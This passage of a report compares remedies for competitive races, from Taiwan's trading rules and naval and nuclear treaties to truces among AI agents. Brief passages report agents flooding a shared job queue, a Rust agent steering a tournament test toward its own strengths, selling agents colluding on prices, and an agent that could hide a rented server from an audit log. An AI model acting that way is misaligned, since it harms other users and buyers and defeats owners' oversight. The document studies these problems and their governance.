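The best evidence from a real exchange comes from Taiwan, which made the opposite change in March 2020, switching from an auction every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the shares of 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones. After the switch, the cost to firms of having their offers picked off by faster or better-informed traders rose by 36.4 percent. Trading costs for investors rose by only 5.1 percent, because the part of the spread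 that covers the firms' other costs and profits fell. For the less heavily traded shares, the two effects cancelled out.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports smaller spreads and more stable prices under continuous trading. The switch happened just as the pandemic reached financial markets, so both results depend on how well the comparison market shows what would have happened in Taiwan without the switch. Indriawan and colleagues matched individual companies and found higher costs whether or not they included the worst months of the pandemic, which makes their result somewhat more convincing. Citadel Securities is also a large trading firm with a commercial interest in how exchanges work.

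Both studies found that trading volume rose. Exchanges earn fees on volume, so an exchange that ends a speed race may lose money by helping its customers. Indriawan and colleagues suggest this is why so few exchanges have tried batch auctions. By 2021, only one American operator had permission to hold them, on one of its smaller exchanges, and it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

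The same idea could help with the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded. If the system gave each agent one ticket a minute in a draw for the next free slot, sending more requests wouldn't improve an agent's chances. A person sending one request by hand would have the same chance as any agent, as long as one owner couldn't enter as a hundred agents.

### Treaties between states

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total weight of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years, and the countries scrapped dozens of ships, some of them unfinished.

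No inspectors checked any of this. The countries had to tell each other the size of each new ship and when they started work on it. A battleship is hard to hide, but other countries can't easily judge its exact weight. Italy later built four heavy cruisers that were each more than 1,000 tons over the treaty's limit and didn't admit it.

The Washington treaty limited the size of a cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the navies began building cruisers right up to that size. In 1930 another treaty limited how many the three largest navies could have. Many Japanese officers resented a cap that kept their navy smaller than the American and British ones. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. By then taxpayers had saved a lot of money, but many shipyard workers had lost their jobs.

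Nuclear rivalry shifted in a similar way after 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the number of launchers for their long-range missiles. Each side checked the other by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with these checks. But the agreement didn't limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so a country could replace its single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, tripling its warheads without adding a launcher. Both countries made this kind of replacement on a large scale, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986.

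An earlier treaty did much more for bystanders, although it didn't limit weapons. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from far away. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Testing then moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The race continued, but far less fallout reached people downwind. France and China didn't join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

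A rule about how rivals compete can therefore help outsiders more than a limit on how hard they compete. For example, if two agents moved their fight over a program to an isolated machine, they would waste just as much effort, but they wouldn't take down a service that other people use.

### Truces between software agents

When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders, their truces were more like arbitration than an arms treaty. In some, the agents asked a human to settle the conflict. A manager responsible for all three could do that easily and could revoke the access of any agent that ignored the decision. Agents belonging to three different companies would have no such manager.

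Other agents settled the dispute with a tournament, and nothing forced the losers to accept the result. The Rust agent pushed for a test that suited its own strengths, much as states push for limits that suit theirs. Nobody asked the program's users what they wanted, and they might have preferred the version that caused the fewest interruptions to the fastest one.

Anthropic suggests that agents might stop flooding a system with requests if they had a shared forum for agreeing on common rules, though this would depend on their instructions and motives. Agents could also use such a channel to agree on prices, as Anthropic's selling agents showed.

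*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to help agents cooperate. Six language models, each told to maximise its own score, played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player has an incentive not to. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the gain |
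|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but agents see each other's past choices | 23–32% |
| Repetition | Agents keep playing the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | Agents can let a program with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switched to whichever models earned the most. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 percent with repetition, mediators and contracts, so competition between models needn't destroy cooperation. Reputation did worst, and giving agents a longer record that also covered their partners' past partners made the results even worse. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record.

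The first game in this report shows how a contract works. Each agent gets 5 if both hold back and 3 if both escalate, while a lone escalator gets 7 and leaves the other with 1. Suppose they sign a contract that makes an agent pay the other 3 if it escalates. An agent that escalates alone now gets 4, less than the 5 it gets if both hold back. An agent that holds back against an escalator also gets 4, more than the 3 it gets by escalating too. Each agent therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

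Two sellers in a cartel could use the same contract to punish each other for cutting prices. Like any truce, the contract helps outsiders only if the competition it stops was hurting them.

In the experiment, software carried out every contract automatically. Real agents would need someone to hold the money and check who had escalated. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each owner signs its agents' records. They point out that a signature shows that the owner stands by the record, not that the action took place. An agent that secretly used a rented server could leave it out of the log, much as Italy understated the weight of its cruisers.

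### Who could enforce a remedy

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their framework for the Australian government, and it distinguishes three settings where agents meet. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a platform with common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The table shows how the remedies above apply in each setting.

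| Remedy | One owner | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for effort | Owner charges each agent's budget | Platform charges per request | Each service charges its visitors, and governments tax local owners |
| Limit the amount | Owner runs a scheduler | Platform caps each verified owner | Each service sets its own limit, and nobody caps the total |
| Reward small leads less | Owner changes how it hands out work | Platform changes its rules | Each service can change only its own rules |
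| Agree to stop | A manager decides | Platform holds deposits and settles disputes | Rivals rely on reputation and repeated dealings |

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails on a shared platform because an owner whose agents go easy on a resource soon loses out to owners whose agents don't. In the contest above, if one rival limits itself to 50 units, the other's best response is about 174. The restrained rival then wins only 22 percent of the time and ends up with 17 instead of 25. Its restraint cuts the harm to outsiders from 100 to 45, but few owners would accept the lower return for long.

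A platform can solve this by making the rules apply to everyone. Reid and colleagues suggest prices, quotas, and automatic pauses when total use passes a threshold. They recommend keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it. To detect price-fixing, they suggest watching for sellers whose prices move together, because agents can collude without exchanging messages. The platform would also have to require owners to monitor their agents, since owners usually profit when their agents collude. Reid and colleagues don't test how well these measures work.

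A platform's interests may also differ from those of outsiders. The owner of a flooded server wants fewer requests, and so do its other users. But an exchange that earns fees on volume, or a blockchain network that collects fees from bots, may prefer the race to continue. In those cases a regulator may have to impose the remedy, which it can do if it and the platform are in the same country or their governments cooperate.

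On the open internet, agents often have no verifiable identity, so an agent that breaks a promise can come back under a new name. Reputation was also the weakest arrangement in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, even though their agents couldn't fake a record. An owner can still limit its agents' spending, and a website can refuse or slow down agents that visit it. But a crawler that one library turns away may spend more time on another library's site.
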